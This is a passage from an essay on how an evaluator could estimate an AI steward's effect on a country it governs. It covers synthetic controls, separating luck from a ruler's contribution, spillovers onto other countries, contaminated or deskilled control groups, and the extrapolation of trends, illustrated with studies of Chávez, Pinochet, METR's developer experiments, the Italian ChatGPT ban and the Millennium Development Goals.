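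### When the match can be trusted

To say when a good match before the event predicts well after it, Abadie writes down a model of how an indicator behaves when nothing intervenes. In country j and year t it is

Y(0) = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

The first term, δₜ, is a trend that all countries share. Zⱼ stands for characteristics the evaluator can measure, and μⱼ for those she can't, such as how well officials do their jobs. Their effects, θₜ and λₜ, may change from year to year. The last term is temporary random variation. Difference-in-differences is the special case where λₜ is constant, so unmeasured differences between two countries add a fixed gap between their outcomes. Synthetic control also allows for unmeasured characteristics that matter more in some decades than in others.

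The evaluator can't match hidden characteristics directly, so she can only assume that countries whose indicators moved together for a long time are alike in them too. That assumption is reasonable if the match is close and lasts for many years, and if short-lived chance events have little effect on the indicators. Over a short period, donors with quite different hidden characteristics can match the governed country by accident. Adding donors makes such accidents more likely because the procedure can try more combinations. Abadie therefore wants a pool of countries that the researcher has reason to think similar, and he calls including unsuitable ones "a recipe for bias". More years of data don't fix a bad match either.

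A close match can also mislead if the countries averaged to produce it are too different from one another. Averaging a very rich country with a very poor one may give a middling income, but a middle-income country won't necessarily respond to a pandemic or a fall in oil prices as the average of those two would.

If investors start moving money two years before a handover because they expect it, those two years already contain some of the steward's effect, so the matching period should end before them. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller ended their comparison in 2003 because they thought about a decade was a reasonable limit for a plausible prediction. A steward might govern for fifty years. By then the donor countries would have had revolutions and inventions of their own, and weights based on data from before the handover would be little help in predicting the fiftieth year.

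The method assumes that some weighted average of the donors can match the governed country. No average can match a country richer than every donor, because an average never exceeds its largest member. In the German study, Switzerland was the richest country for most of the years before 1990, and its closest synthetic match consisted entirely of the United States. The procedure also matched Portugal, the poorest country, badly. Abadie and his co-authors advise against using the method in such cases.

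An evaluator who uses the nearest permitted average anyway will err in a predictable direction. Suppose a governed country has child mortality of 12 at the handover, and the best donor is country C from the earlier example, with 15. The nearest permitted average puts all the weight on C, whose mortality falls to 10 over the next decade. If the governed country would have reached 7 under its old government, the evaluator credits a steward that changes nothing with a reduction of 3. If the country is worse off than every donor, the error is reversed, and a competent steward appears to fail.

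Regression, the standard statistical tool for such comparisons, will produce a perfect match even here because it allows weights below zero or above one. With a weight of 1.2 on C and −0.2 on A, the baseline at the handover is 1.2 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 12, as required. The evaluator has extended a line beyond the last country on it and assumed that the line stays straight. In the German study, regression gave negative weights to Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain. Abadie and colleagues point out that researchers rarely calculate these weights, so most never notice how far they have extrapolated.

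A country can also be an outlier in ways that the measured characteristics don't capture. The first countries to hand their government to an AI would probably be unusual. One might be home to the company that built the AI, or its politics might have broken down so badly that people were desperate for an alternative. The quality that led to the handover might also have changed the country's path without one, and the evaluator would be matching the country with donors that lack that quality.

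Readers usually learn about synthetic control from cases where it worked. *Springboards to overconfidence* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes this as a general fault of papers about methods, including the writer's own. The post followed an argument about a paper on crime rates in Philadelphia, in which the writer thought a synthetic control had gone badly wrong.

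### Verdicts on human rulers

Hugo Chávez governed Venezuela from 1999 until his death in 2013, and for much of that time his admirers could cite good figures. In an article on his record, the Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes a 2007 speech in which the economist Joseph Stiglitz called the country's growth "very impressive". Growth alone shows that things improved, but not whether Chávez was responsible.

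In *The economic consequences of Hugo Chavez*, Grier and Maynard compared Venezuela's income, poverty, health and inequality with synthetic controls, mixtures of similar countries that represent what they call "business as usual". Each indicator needs its own control, since a mixture that tracks Venezuelan income may not track its death rate. Income per person fell dramatically relative to the control. Poverty, health and inequality all improved under Chávez, but they also improved in the controls, so Grier and Maynard concluded that they could not attribute the gains to his government.

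An improvement in the controls shows only that Chávez doesn't deserve credit for all of Venezuela's improvement. If poverty fell by ten points in Venezuela and by six in its synthetic control, he could still be responsible for the other four. Even so, the study rules out the simplest argument in his favour, that life got better for the poor while he was in charge.

A skeptic could object that the donor countries don't account for oil. Venezuela depends on oil exports, and the price of oil rose enormously during the first decade of Chávez's rule. If most of the weight falls on countries that don't export oil, the baseline leaves out a windfall that any Venezuelan government would have enjoyed. The true loss of income would then be larger than the estimate, and some of the social gains would be due more to the oil price than to Chávez. Restricting the pool to oil exporters means relying on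 countries with very different politics and populations, which may be a worse match in every other respect.

Chávez's opponents attempted a coup in 2002, and a strike that began that December shut down much of the oil industry for about two months. His supporters can also fairly ask why he should answer for the damage. Subtracting the baseline outcome from the actual one can't separate what a ruler does from what others do in response, because neither would have happened in the baseline world. People deciding whether to hand power to a steward should count any sabotage its rule would provoke, but including that sabotage is unfair when judging how well the steward governs.

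A skeptic can also doubt that "business as usual" describes the donor countries, since several Latin American governments expanded their social programmes in the same years. If such countries are given much of the weight, the comparison is between Chávez and other reformers, and it can't show what reform itself achieved. It is still roughly right for asking whether Venezuelans would have been better off with someone else.

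The method also gives an unfavorable result for a right-wing ruler, Augusto Pinochet. He seized power in Chile in 1973, and his admirers credit him with the rapid growth that came later. According to *Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle* (2022), Chilean income per person stayed far below its synthetic control for at least the first fifteen years after the coup, and the boom of 1985–1997 did not depend on his autocracy. An evaluator who looked only at the boom years would have reached a different conclusion. Chile's economic crisis at the time of the coup also complicates the comparison, because countries often recover from crises whoever governs.

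Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined 50 populist leaders who held power between 1900 and 2018. According to the online notes *Syntetic Control*, their 2020 draft found that after fifteen years, income per person was 10% lower than under a plausible non-populist leader, and inequality had not declined. An average over 50 leaders is much harder to attribute to bad luck than a single leader's record, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

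### How much of a record is luck

People study Chávez and Pinochet because their records are striking, and striking records are often partly due to chance. A synthetic control removes the effect of luck that a country shares with its donor countries, such as a world recession, but not of luck specific to that country, such as a drought, a mineral discovery or a neighbour's civil war. Crediting a ruler with the whole gap between the country and its synthetic control assumes that this country-specific luck had no net effect.

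It is hard to tell from ordinary changes of government whether rulers affect growth, because voters and generals tend to remove leaders when the economy is already in trouble. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken instead studied leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War, 57 of whom had enough data. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy, so the date on which the country changes its leader is close to random.

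They tested whether growth shifted more around these leaders' deaths, in either direction, than it does at ordinary times, and found that it did. They could not use the average change in growth because some successors are better than the leader they replace and some are worse, so the average could be zero even if leaders mattered a great deal. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where fewer institutions limit what the leader can do, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

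Leaders matter, at least where little restrains them, but we may not be able to tell which leaders were good. *Leader Value Added* (2020), by William Easterly and Steven Pennings, applies to national leaders a method that education economists use to estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' test scores. One class's high scores may be due to the pupils rather than the teacher, so the method moves each teacher's estimate towards the average, and moves it furthest when there is little data. Easterly and Pennings found that average growth during a leader's time in office is mostly uninformative about what the leader contributed.

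The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose growth under a ruler exceeds the baseline by g percentage points a year, averaged over T years. Let L be the standard deviation of rulers' true effects and N that of a country's private luck in a single year. If luck is independent from year to year, and true effects average zero, the best estimate of the ruler's own contribution is

g × L² / (L² + N²/T)

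Suppose L = 1.5, from Jones and Olken, and N = 5, which is plausible for a poor country with a volatile economy. If the ruler serves ten years and growth beats the baseline by 3 points a year, the fraction is 2.25 / (2.25 + 2.5), or 0.47, so the best estimate of the ruler's contribution is 1.4 of those 3 points. The fraction would be 0.31 after five years and 0.64 after twenty.

Luck can persist for years, as when a commodity boom lasts a decade. Extra years then add much less information than the formula implies, and a ruler whose whole term coincides with one boom may be impossible to judge.

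A further problem is that nobody has a value of L for an AI steward. Jones and Olken could estimate how much rulers differ because they had data on dozens of them. With one steward there is no spread to measure, and the human figure may not apply. A steward that makes most high-stakes decisions resembles an unconstrained autocrat more than a prime minister, so its effect on growth, good or bad, could well be larger than a typical human leader's. The evaluator cannot determine L from the steward's record, but the credit she assigns depends on it. If she sets L at 3 instead of 1.5, the fraction after ten years rises from 0.47 to 0.78, and she credits the steward with 2.3 points instead of 1.4 for the same record.

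A single AI steward would not provide the natural experiment that Jones and Olken had. They could study leaders who died in office from causes such as heart attacks, at times unrelated to how their countries were doing. An AI steward does not die this way, and one territory with one handover offers only one change of ruler to study. People also chose the date of that handover, for reasons probably connected with how things were going.

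Adding countries would help far more than waiting longer. If copies of the same AI governed ten countries for ten years, and luck in each country was independent, N²/T in the formula would fall from 2.5 to 0.25. With L back at 1.5, the fraction would be 0.9, and the evaluator could accept the average result across the ten countries with little adjustment. The baselines for all ten would still have to come from countries that people govern.

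## When no country is left unaffected

All the estimates in the previous section assume that the steward's rule changes nothing in the countries it doesn't govern. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference, or spillovers. A steward would probably cause a lot of interference. Other countries would buy its medicines and copy its policies, their firms would have to compete with its exports, and some of their best engineers would move to the places it governs.

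### Which way the error runs

Suppose governed countries reach 120 on the index of how well people live and would have reached 110 without the steward. The steward's true credit is 10 points. The other countries would also have reached 110 without the steward, so they would be a perfect baseline if it did not affect them.

Now suppose the steward's inventions lift those outsiders from 110 to 115. The evaluator subtracts 115 from 120 and gives the steward a credit of 5, half of what it deserves. If its rule instead drains them of talent and investment, they end at 104 and the credit is 16. In general,

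measured credit = effect on governed countries − effect on outsiders

so a steward loses credit for helping its neighbours and gains credit for harming them.

The error can reverse the ranking of two stewards. If half of humanity lives in governed countries, the steward that lifts outsiders raises the world average by 7.5 points, and the steward that drains them raises it by 2. Under the comparison, the first gets 5 points of credit and the second gets 16. If only a fifth of humanity lives in governed countries, the draining steward leaves the average person 2.8 points worse off but still gets 16 points of credit.

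Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, define a quantity that counts everyone. They call it the population average policy effect:

E[Y(D, S) − Y(0, 0)]

Here D is 1 for a governed country and 0 for any other, and S is the country's exposure, or how strongly the steward's rule elsewhere affects it. Y(D, S) is the outcome that occurs, Y(0, 0) is the outcome in a world with no steward, and E is the average over the population. With half of humanity governed, this effect is 7.5 for the first steward and 2 for the second. Celli and her co-authors think it is arguably the most relevant effect for policy. It is certainly the relevant one for Bentham's Bulldog's argument, which compares whole worlds.

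### What an evaluator can still estimate

Celli and colleagues study two families of methods for estimating a policy's effects. Comparison methods, such as difference-in-differences, take the baseline from places the policy did not reach. Forecast-based methods predict each place's baseline from its own past. Which effects each family can recover depends on how far the spillovers reach and whether the evaluator knows where they go.

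| Who feels the spillovers | Comparison methods can estimate | Forecast-based methods can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The effect on governed countries | The effect on governed countries |
| Some countries, and she knows which | The effects on governed countries, on exposed outsiders and on the whole population, and the effect of being governed at a given exposure | The same, except for the effect of being governed at a given exposure |
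| Some countries, but she doesn't know which | None of these | The effects on governed countries and on the whole population |
| Every country | Only the effect of being governed at a given exposure, and only if she can measure exposure | The effects on governed countries, on outsiders and on the whole population |

A steward that ran one remote island might have almost no spillovers. If it ran a country that lay on a large river and traded little, the evaluator could list the countries downstream and drop them from the donor pool. She could also compare the downstream countries with those left in the pool to estimate the spillover.

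Her position is much worse if the steward's discoveries spread through unmapped contacts among scientists. Some countries may still be unaffected, but she can't tell which, so she can't use them for a clean comparison.

A steward that governs a large part of the world economy probably affects every country, if only through oil prices and interest rates. Celli and colleagues give the example of better public transport in one part of a city, which changes rents in every neighbourhood as people move. A researcher could still compare that city with other cities, but there is no second world economy to compare with ours.

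Forecasting depends on assumptions of its own, although the table makes it look like a much better choice. People must not have changed their behaviour in anticipation of the handover, and the past must contain enough information to predict the outcome. The relationship between past and future that held before the handover must also be one that would have continued without the steward. Celli and colleagues recommend forecasts mainly for the short and medium term.

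### Clean controls that are not clean

Celli and colleagues simulated a policy on a map of the United States to see how much a wrong guess about spillovers matters. Each of the 200 runs assigned an invented policy to 200 of 3,109 counties, chosen at random. The policy raised an outcome by 5 in those counties, and every county, treated or not, gained another 1.2 for each treated county on its border. The average effect across all counties was 0.77.

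When the researchers gave the comparison method the correct list of affected counties, its estimate was almost exactly right. They then replaced the list with a plausible guess that counted a county as exposed only if its centre lay within 30 km of a treated county's centre. On average, this rule missed 826 of the 928 untreated counties that the policy had reached. Those counties went into the control group, and the estimated population effect dropped to 0.36, less than half the true value. The estimate hardly varied from run to run, so an evaluator would have had no warning that it was wrong. A radius of 60 km gave a better estimate, 0.65.

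The forecasts of what each county would have done without the policy didn't use the list, so a bad list couldn't affect this estimate. Averaged over the 200 runs, both forecasting methods came within 0.06 of the truth. But their estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across runs, which is most of the size of the effect they were trying to measure. This is probably because the simulated counties shared random shocks, which can't be forecast but cancel out when counties are compared with each other. An evaluator of a steward has only one run, so can't average out this variation. The simulation also made forecasting easier, because nothing except the policy changed the way the counties developed.

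When the researchers let spillovers reach every county, they could not use the comparison method, but the forecasts did about as well as before.

In July 1994 terrorists attacked a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, and the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Ten years later, Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky reported that car theft had fallen by about 75% on the guarded blocks relative to other blocks, with no appreciable effect one or two blocks away. They acknowledged that thieves might have gone elsewhere.

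Celli and colleagues estimated the effects on car thefts per block both ways for August 1994, the first full month of protection.

| Blocks | Number | Comparison | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 37 | −0.035 | −0.049 |
| One block away | 161 | −0.085 | −0.035 |
| Two blocks away | 226 | +0.023 | +0.064 |
| Further away | 452 | 0 (assumed) | +0.041 |
| All blocks | 876 | −0.011 | +0.029 |

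The comparison's overall figure is too small to distinguish from zero. According to the forecast figures, total theft rose. Multiplying those figures by the number of blocks gives about 7 fewer thefts on the guarded blocks and those next to them, and about 33 more on the rest.

Celli and colleagues interpret this as displacement, with thieves moving to streets slightly further away. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because thieves would have had to replace 7 thefts in one place with 33 in another. The researchers also mention that the police guarding the buildings may have been taken from patrols elsewhere. Or car theft may have been rising across the city that August. The forecasts relied on less than four months of earlier data, and their margins of error reflect differences between blocks, so they don't account for a citywide rise. A placebo test on early July, before the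 attack, found no significant effect overall, which is somewhat reassuring.

The two methods also produced different results. If the forecasts were right, guarded blocks should have done better than distant ones by 0.090 thefts. The comparison found a difference of 0.035, but its margin of error is wide enough to allow either figure. The disagreement leaves it unclear whether the policy did any good overall, and an evaluator of a steward could easily face the same uncertainty.

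### Comparing heavily with lightly governed places

If the steward affects every country, the evaluator can still compare outcomes in regions it governs to different degrees. Suppose it makes 80% of the high-stakes decisions in some regions and 20% in others that are otherwise alike. The heavily governed regions reach 122 on the index and the lightly governed ones reach 116, so the index is one point higher for each additional ten percentage points of decisions the steward makes. If the evaluator extends that line to a region where the steward decides nothing, she gets a baseline of 114 and credits the steward with 8 points in the heavily governed regions and 2 in the lightly governed ones.

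But a region where the steward decides nothing is still in a world with a steward. Let B be the index in a world without one, and let c be whatever the steward's existence adds to every region, no matter who makes the decisions there. Then

index = B + c + 0.1 × (percentage of decisions the steward makes)

She can infer from the two observations that B + c = 114, but not how the 114 is divided between B and c, and the credit depends on that division.

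| Effect common to all regions (c) | True baseline (B) | Credit where it decides 80% | Credit where it decides 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, from cheap medicines | 109 | 13 | 7 |
| 0 | 114 | 8 | 2 |
| −5, from a worldwide slump | 119 | 3 | −3 |

Macroeconomists call this problem the missing intercept, after the point where a fitted line meets the axis. It arises when they compare regions that received a lot of government spending with regions that received little. The comparison can show that the first group gained relative to the second, but it leaves out the effects of any rise in taxes or interest rates that affected both. Economists often estimate these shared effects with a model of the whole economy, so the answer depends on how accurate the model is.

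Adding regions doesn't help, since c is the same in all of them. The analysis by Celli and colleagues has the same limit. When every place is exposed, comparing governed and ungoverned places with equal exposure gives the effect of being governed in a world that already has a steward. A country would want to know that effect before deciding whether to join, but it doesn't show whether the world should have had a steward.

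### People who no longer work without AI

Although no one has observed an AI steward contaminating a control group, researchers who study ordinary AI tools already have trouble finding people who work without them, or who work as well without them as they used to.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when studying programmers (METR 2026). In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. That August, it started a second experiment with 57 developers, who listed their tasks in advance. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

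By then more developers were turning down the study because they didn't want to give up AI for half of their work. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks so they wouldn't risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

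In the raw results, AI reduced working time by 18% for developers who had been in the first experiment and by 4% for new recruits. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. METR considers the data unreliable and believes the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are the ones AI would have helped most.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a 6% speedup for the whole sample. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped those about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the sample. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, and warns that no such adjustment can truly correct for missing data.

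METR is redesigning the study. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then hold back fewer individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

A region that stayed under human government as a control group would have a similar problem. The people who expected most from the steward would move away or campaign to join it. Those who remained would tend to have the least to gain, so a comparison would understate what the steward does for everyone else.

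### People who have got worse without AI

The error favours the steward if people in the control group have lost some of their skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel, which they then used on some days and not on others. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

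| Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 25.3% |

Detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the doctors had the tool, although that difference is not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomized trials of these tools have exaggerated their benefit in the same way, because the unaided doctors in those trials had also been working with AI.

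The evidence for lost skill is suggestive but not strong. The 6-point fall in unaided detection is statistically significant and remains after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the two periods being compared differed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. The patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas, and doctors with nearly twice the workload may have been less thorough. Either explanation would also account for the low detection rate *with* AI. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

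Still, the effect would matter a great deal for judging a steward, even if three months with a detection tool are only a distant analogy. Suppose that ten years after a handover an evaluator switches the steward off in one province and lets human officials govern there for a year. If they do badly, the steward seems to deserve a lot of credit. But the officials are out of practice after ten years, so their performance understates what people who had never stopped governing could have done. The handover may not have caused all of the decline, since people who kept control but relied heavily on AI advisers might also have lost some of their skill. The evaluator should include in her baseline only the part of the decline that would have happened without the handover. She would need records from before the handover even to estimate that part roughly.

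### People who were supposed to be without AI

Cutting people off from an AI doesn't guarantee a clean control group either. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Economists saw the ban as a natural experiment, with Italian programmers as the control group and programmers in neighbouring countries as the group with access.

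Italians had plenty of ways around the ban. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, they could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Guides to evading the block soon appeared online. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative evidence that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and to encrypted routing.

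They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it for more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Experienced Italian programmers showed no systematic change in overall output, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced ones became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because they were no longer losing time to the chatbot's mistakes. The paper replaced the previous year's version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which had reported that Italian output fell by around half for two days.

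Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. They argue that a few days are too short to show such effects because software projects have long cycles of design, coding and testing. They also tested whether evasion of the ban had distorted their results and concluded that it probably had not done so materially.

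If they are wrong about evasion, it is easy to see how the estimate would change. When a fraction q of the people in the banned group keep using an equally good AI, and the tool helps everyone by the same amount,

measured effect = (1 − q) × true effect

If 40% of Italian programmers had got around the ban, a measured loss of 6.4% would mean a true loss of 10.7%. The true loss could well be larger, since the programmers who bothered to get around the ban are probably those who benefit most from the tool.

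A steward would be far more capable than ChatGPT was in 2023, so people would be more tempted to evade a ban on consulting it. Officials in a human-governed country might secretly send it their hardest problems and present the answers as their own. Some use of AI advice belongs in the human-led baseline. But if those officials nearly always do what the steward recommends, the steward is effectively governing their country, and comparing it with the officially steward-governed countries will show almost no difference, however good or bad the steward is.

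## Extending the trend from before the handover

When the steward's influence reaches every country, the evaluator can still use the years before the handover for comparison. She fits a curve to an indicator's past values and extends it beyond the handover as her baseline. Researchers call this design an interrupted time series. Celli and colleagues found that forecast-based counterfactuals can remain valid despite spillovers. However, they are much more vulnerable to other changes, because the evaluator also credits the steward with the effects of anything else that happens around the time of the handover.

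### Child mortality under four trends

Suppose that 36 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five at the time of the handover, and 20 fifteen years later. A baseline frozen at 36 gives the steward a credit of 16. But child mortality has been falling for decades under human governments, so the evaluator has to ask how fast it would have gone on falling. If people would have cut it by a fraction r every year, then after fifteen years

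baseline = 36 × (1 − r)¹⁵

| Yearly decline without the steward | Baseline | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (frozen) | 36.0 | +16.0 |
| 2% | 26.6 | +6.6 |
| 3% | 22.8 | +2.8 |
| 4% | 19.5 | −0.5 |
| 5% | 16.7 | −3.3 |

The credit is zero if the baseline is a decline of about 3.8% a year. Near that rate, changing the baseline by one percentage point is enough to turn a success into a failure.

All these rates are realistic. Lange and Klasen (2015), in *How the New International Goal for Child Mortality Is Unfair to Africa*, calculated how fast child mortality fell in developing countries in each decade, using World Bank data. The last two columns below apply their rates to the example. (The rates are slopes of the logarithm of mortality, so the baseline is 36 × e^(−15r).)

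| Region | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | Credit at the 1990s rate | Credit at the 2000s rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 2.8% | 3.1% | 6.2% | +2.5 | −5.7 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.8% | +5.7 | −2.6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.4% | 5.1% | 4.7% | −3.3 | −2.3 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6.8% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| South Asia | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
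| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% | +10.1 | −0.6 |

In sub-Saharan Africa, an evaluator who extended the trend of the 1990s would give the steward a credit of 10. If she instead extended the trend of the 2000s, she would find a small shortfall, even though the steward's record is the same.

### Fitting and testing a curve

The evaluator needs an indicator that people have measured the same way for a long time, since a new method of counting can look like a change in the world. She then chooses which past years to use (the window) and what type of curve to fit (the functional form). A longer window averages out more random variation, but a shorter one is safer if the pace of progress has changed. As with a synthetic control, the window should end before people began to anticipate the handover.

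Before she trusts the curve, she can test it on years whose outcome she already knows. She sets aside the last ten years before the handover, fits the curve to the earlier years, and compares its forecast with what happened.

Suppose child mortality was 89.8 thirty years before the handover, 73.4 twenty years before, 54.1 ten years before, and 36.0 at the handover. It fell by 2% a year in the first of those decades, 3% in the second and 4% in the third. Here are four curves she might reasonably try.

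| Curve | Forecast for the handover year, made ten years earlier | Baseline fifteen years after the handover | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage decline, fitted to the whole window | 42.0 | 22.8 | +2.8 |
| Constant percentage decline, fitted to the latest decade | 39.9 | 19.5 | −0.5 |
| Percentage decline that rises by one point each decade | 36.0 | 15.8 | −4.2 |
| Straight line through the latest decade | 34.8 | 8.9 | −11.1 |

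The true figure for the handover year was 36.0, so the first curve was much too pessimistic. Progress was speeding up, and the curve didn't account for it. If she uses this curve, some of the credit she gives the steward will be for an acceleration that began under human government.

The third curve passes the test perfectly, though the numbers are invented. But it implies declines of 5%, 6% and then 7% a year in the coming decades, and there are reasons to doubt that. Lange and Klasen expect further gains in Africa to get harder as health services run out of cheap measures and have to improve the everyday delivery of care. The straight line also does well, missing by only 1.2, but it would bring child mortality to zero about twenty years after the handover, so a curve that forecasts ten years well can still give implausible results soon afterwards.

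Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If she repeats the test from many past dates and for many countries, she can also use the forecast errors to decide how wide an interval to put around the baseline. Suppose fifteen-year forecasts of this kind typically miss by 20%. A baseline of 19.5 then has a range from 15.6 to 23.4, and the steward's credit lies between −4.4 and +3.4. She would have to report that she can't tell whether the steward did better than people would have.

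The choice of curve changed a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate based on a forecast of only two years. In May 2022 the WHO estimated that Germany had suffered about 195,000 more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than it would have without the COVID-19 pandemic. It had predicted the normal number of deaths with a flexible curve, which followed a dip in 2019 and kept falling. Statisticians objected, and the WHO refitted the trend and cut its estimate to about 122,000. The revision was this large even though Germany has excellent death records and the forecast covered a small fraction of the time a steward might govern.

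### Why forecasting one world is harder than forecasting many places

Economists do sometimes measure the effect of a policy that applies to everyone, using forecasts alone. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, explain when this works. They forecast what each person or place would have done without the policy, subtract the forecast from what happened, and average the differences:

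estimated effect = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the observed outcome for unit i, ŷᵢ is the forecast, and n is the number of units.

The individual forecasts can be very poor, as long as they are unbiased on average, so that those that are too high balance those that are too low. Forecasters normally aim for accuracy and accept a little bias if it makes their typical error smaller. Botosaru and her co-authors argue that this is a mistake when estimating an average over many units, because averaging removes scatter but not bias.

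Suppose one method of forecasting child mortality has no bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of 5. A second method overestimates mortality by 2 on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of only 2. If errors in different countries are independent, the typical error of an average over n countries is √(bias² + SD²/n), where SD is the standard deviation of the errors for individual countries.

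| Countries averaged | Unbiased method | Biased but steadier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With a hundred countries, the unbiased method is four times as accurate. With one country, it is the worse of the two.

The same thing happens with the choice of curve. In the simplest version of Botosaru and colleagues' method, the forecast for next year is a weighted sum of the latest figures, with weights that add up to one:

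- With no trend, the forecast is the latest figure, y₀. This is the frozen baseline.
- With a straight trend, it is 2y₀ − y₁, where y₁ is the figure from the year before.
- With a curved trend, it is 3y₀ − 3y₁ + y₂.

All three forecasts are unbiased if the outcome fluctuates around a fixed level or wanders at random. If it has a steady underlying trend, the curve must be at least as complex as the trend to avoid bias, so the frozen baseline is biased for child mortality. But each added term makes the forecast more sensitive to noise. If every yearly figure contains an independent random error of size 1, the errors in the three forecasts have sizes 1, 2.2 and 4.4. Averaging over a thousand towns reduces the largest of these errors to 0.14.

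Nobody knows how complex the true trend is, and Botosaru and colleagues give no reliable way to estimate it. They suggest reporting results for several curves, from a flat line to a cubic, and running placebo tests with false starting dates.

With a steward of all humanity, results can be averaged over nearly two hundred countries, but the method assumes that no unforeseeable shock, such as a pandemic or a worldwide boom, hits all of them after the policy starts. If the forecast errors of any two countries have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the unbiased method over 190 countries leaves a typical error of 2.8, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent. Adding more countries would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining error is common to every country.

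Two ways of extending a trend can agree on average and still disagree about particular countries. Lange and Klasen projected child mortality in 2030 for 132 developing countries, once by extending each country's latest rate of decline and once by letting that rate drift back towards normal. The two methods gave almost the same result on average. But of the 43 African countries that had yet to bring mortality down to 20 per 1,000, nine would do so by 2030 under the first method and only two under the second. An evaluator with only one world is in the same position as someone forecasting one of those countries, so agreement on the average offers little reassurance.

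Analysts can remove the effect of a shared shock from an estimate in two ways. One requires a control group that experienced the shock but not the policy, which a world under one steward doesn't have. The other uses a second indicator that the shock affected and the policy did not. Such an indicator is easy to think of for a programme that only buys mosquito nets, but a steward that makes most of a society's high-stakes decisions would affect nearly everything worth measuring.

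### The Millennium Development Goals

The Millennium Development Goals may be the closest real case to a steward of the whole world. They came from the United Nations Millennium Declaration, which the leaders of 189 countries adopted in September 2000. The eight goals, set for 2015, included cutting child mortality by two-thirds from its 1990 level. Almost every country took part, so researchers who wanted to know whether the goals had worked had no control group. A global steward would leave researchers without a baseline in the same way, though its effect should be easier to detect because goals are a far weaker influence than a government.

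The UN published a frozen baseline. According to McArthur and Zhang's *Six Things to Know About Child Survival Since 2000*, the UN stressed that 100 million more children would have died since 1990 if mortality rates had stayed where they were. That figure measures how much child survival improved, and much of the improvement came before the goals existed.

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, looked for a change of pace. He took 19 of the official indicators, with yearly figures from 1990 to 2010, and fitted this model:

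log y = a + b·t + c·D + d·P

Here, t is time, D is 0 before a possible break and 1 from then on, and P is the number of years since the break. The coefficient b is the old trend, c is a sudden jump, and d is the change in that trend. Each country could also have its own trend and response.

He tested every year from 1992 to 2008 as the possible date of the break, rather than assuming it was 2000, and kept the one that fitted best. Because testing seventeen dates makes a false positive more likely, he also required a much stricter significance level, about 0.003 instead of 0.05. He reasoned that an acceleration that began in 2000 or earlier could not be an effect of the declaration, because the leaders signed it only in September 2000.

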